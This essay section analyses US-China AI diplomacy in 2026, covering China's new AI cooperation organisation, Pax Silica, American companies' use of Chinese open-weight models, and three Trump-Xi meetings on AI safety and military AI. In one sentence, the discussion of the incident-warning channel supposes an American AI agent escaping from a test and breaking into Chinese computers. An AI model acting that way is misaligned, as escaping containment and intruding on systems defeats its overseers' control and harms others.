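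The founding agreement commits the organisation to the purposes of the UN Charter and to "extensive consultation, joint contribution, and shared benefits", according to China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its aims are to promote cooperation and global governance, and to make AI development beneficial, safe and fair. China Daily lists no voting rules, budget or duty on any member to share a particular technology. "Extensive consultation" could mean that members decide by consensus, or that they discuss decisions but the strongest member prevails. China will probably have the most influence under either reading, because it proposed the organisation, will host it and is much stronger in AI than any other founder. The United States had a majority at Intelsat, but the interim agreements specified how many votes the other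 members needed to block a decision.

President Xi made more specific promises the next day. Over five years, China will provide 5,000 places on AI training courses for people from developing countries. It will also set up centres for applying AI with regional groups such as the African Union and the Arab League, and supply 30 countries with Mazu, a Chinese AI system that gives early warning of dangerous weather. If 130 developing countries divided the training places equally, each would get about eight a year, which could help a small ministry but would not give any country an AI industry.

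In the same speech, Xi said AI should be "a symphony of global cooperation" instead of one country's solo performance, and criticised governments for "overstretching" national security. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group saw the organisation as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of chips, minerals and other things AI needs (Ng and Chan, 2026, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*). The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025, five months after Li's proposal, so each project can look like a reply to the other.

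*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July discussion among policy specialists who were sceptical about both countries' offers. Speakers called the Chinese organisation "more of an optics exercise" and noted that it had no Western members and few African ones. Several asked what Pax Silica had to offer, since it had no public plan. By then Pax Silica had 24 signatories and a nonbinding declaration. The State Department was advertising three awards of between $1 million and $50 million, starting with a pilot project to speed up shipments of chips and minerals through Panama's ports.

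Washington has not tried to join or change the Chinese organisation. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reports that some Chinese commentators think the Trump administration asked for talks on AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after China had signed up 28 partners to the organisation. That is possible, but the two governments had already agreed in May to hold talks.

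### Chinese models in American companies

Chinese companies have shared more than their government has promised to. They publish the weights of many of their best models. Ng and Chan write that these models appeal to people across the developing world and are often cheaper than American ones. Moonshot released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, during the Shanghai conference, where Guterres praised Chinese open models. Some speakers at a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought these releases had done more than China's diplomacy to build other countries' abilities.

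The Chinese government hasn't promised that companies will keep publishing weights. A hospital in Nairobi that runs Kimi K3 can keep using it indefinitely but has no claim to the next version. Speakers at the same discussion noticed that commercial pressure was moving Chinese companies towards staged releases and a mix of open and closed models.

Companies in the United States, China's main rival, also use these models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the practice, which The Record described in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, among others. These companies and many start-ups chose Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. The chairs consider this a security risk and think removing the models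 later could take years. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and want the United States to support its own open models.

Beijing reacted to the H200 in a similar way. In both cases companies wanted a rival's product because it was good value, while officials worried about relying on it and proposed a domestic alternative. But the House chairs can only recommend restrictions, whereas the Chinese government told its companies to stop buying. American officials also worry less about being cut off than about what may be hidden inside the models.

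Many American officials also doubt that Chinese companies are giving away their own work. Anthropic and other American companies accuse them of distillation. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) mentions a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. Beijing calls the distillation charge "groundless". If the American companies are right, Washington is unlikely to see cheap Chinese models as generosity, since the models would be built partly from American research.

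### Sharing with third countries

Both governments offer to share mainly with countries that are not their rivals. Xi's training places are for developing countries, and his cooperation centres are for regional groups that do not include the United States. Pax Silica's members are American allies and partners.

| Offer | Who makes it | Who it is for | Can the giver stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 sales | Nvidia, with Washington's approval | Chinese companies that pass American vetting | Yes, and Nvidia has |
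| Pax Silica projects | The US government | Allies and partners | Yes |
| Training places | The Chinese government | Developing countries | Yes, but trainees keep their skills |
| Mazu weather warnings | The Chinese government | 30 countries | Probably, if China runs the system |
| Open-weight models | Chinese companies | Anyone | Only future models |

More than a year earlier, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) had warned in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that this kind of sharing can reproduce the dependence it is supposed to relieve. They call it a form of soft-power rivalry, like foreign aid, in which poorer countries have to choose a supplier and gain little control over the technology. Earlier bargains give reason for doubt. In global health, poorer countries provide genetic material for research but usually don't get the resulting products, such as those for pandemics. Governments declared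 that space exploration should benefit all humankind, but the great powers still decide most of what happens in space.

They want poorer countries to use whatever bargaining power they have. India, for example, is OpenAI's second-largest market, so it might be able to demand access to frontier models and help building its own. They also ask researchers to work out what sharing is supposed to achieve before designing more schemes.

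Their argument is strongest for chips, cloud services and paid access to models, which a supplier can cut off, and weaker for open-weight models and training. When they published it in April 2025, no supplier had yet cut off friendly countries from the best AI models, but the June 2026 order to Anthropic did so. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica signatories now want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, Guterres called for "locked-in" access for developing countries, which is close to an access guarantee.

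Some countries have more choice than the critique suggests. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the Chinese agreement in July, when its president offered to host a regional office of the new organisation. A country that both sides want can bargain with each of them, but it can also be hurt by their rivalry. Indonesia and Brazil helped found the Chinese organisation in July, and in November they were among the five countries for which Washington required extra chip licences. Washington cited the risk that chips would be diverted to China and did not mention the organisation.

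Wiaterek and Snoeij's account of poorer countries also helps explain why China refused the H200. Beijing feared the same dependence and, unlike most countries, could turn to its own chipmakers. China's promises to poorer countries do little to reassure the United States. Pax Silica does nothing to reassure China, which could see a growing group of countries supplying American AI companies as part of the lead it fears.

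### Three meetings between Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi had three chances to discuss sharing directly, at meetings between May and November 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), but they spent little time on AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* reports that Greer denied any discussion of chip export controls, though Trump said that H200 purchases had come up. China announced that the two governments would hold talks on AI, but Washington had made no similar statement when CSIS published its analysis about a week later.

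The first talks took place in September during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited the White House later that month, the two leaders agreed to hold the talks regularly as a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Bessent said later talks might cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other groups. Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) describes the dialogue's subject as the risks and benefits of AI, and the announcements came no closer to sharing than the word "benefits". A Chinese spokesman said the talks would help make AI work "for good and for all" but did not propose a way to divide the gains.

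American companies were moving towards restraint at about the same time. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in September, while warning that Chinese companies might pull ahead, and that Altman also scaled back OpenAI's development. These steps address Beijing's fears more directly than an offer of money would, but the companies took them unilaterally and could reverse them the same way. Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

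Before the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. Afterwards he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This agreement resembles a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only that Xi called for cooperation on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control, and does not mention a military agreement. Neither account mentions sharing the benefits of AI.

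The agreement on human involvement addresses the danger that a machine might start a war by mistake. It does much less to restrain a country that leads in AI and wants to dominate. The United States could put an officer in charge of every major operation and still use AI to find China's submarines or design its own next weapons. Neither government has explained what counts as "major" or how it would check that the other was complying. The channel for reporting incidents could help if, for example, an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into Chinese computers, because Washington could explain what had happened before Beijing treated it as an attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the public statements do not specify who would answer the messages or what either side would do next.

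The leaders have made more progress on trade. According to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), they have a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods and a truce that lasts until 10 January 2027. Chen told Ng that farm goods are much easier to agree on than AI and chips. Bessent said that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI, but he also said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, when the tariff cuts and the truce will still need a decision.
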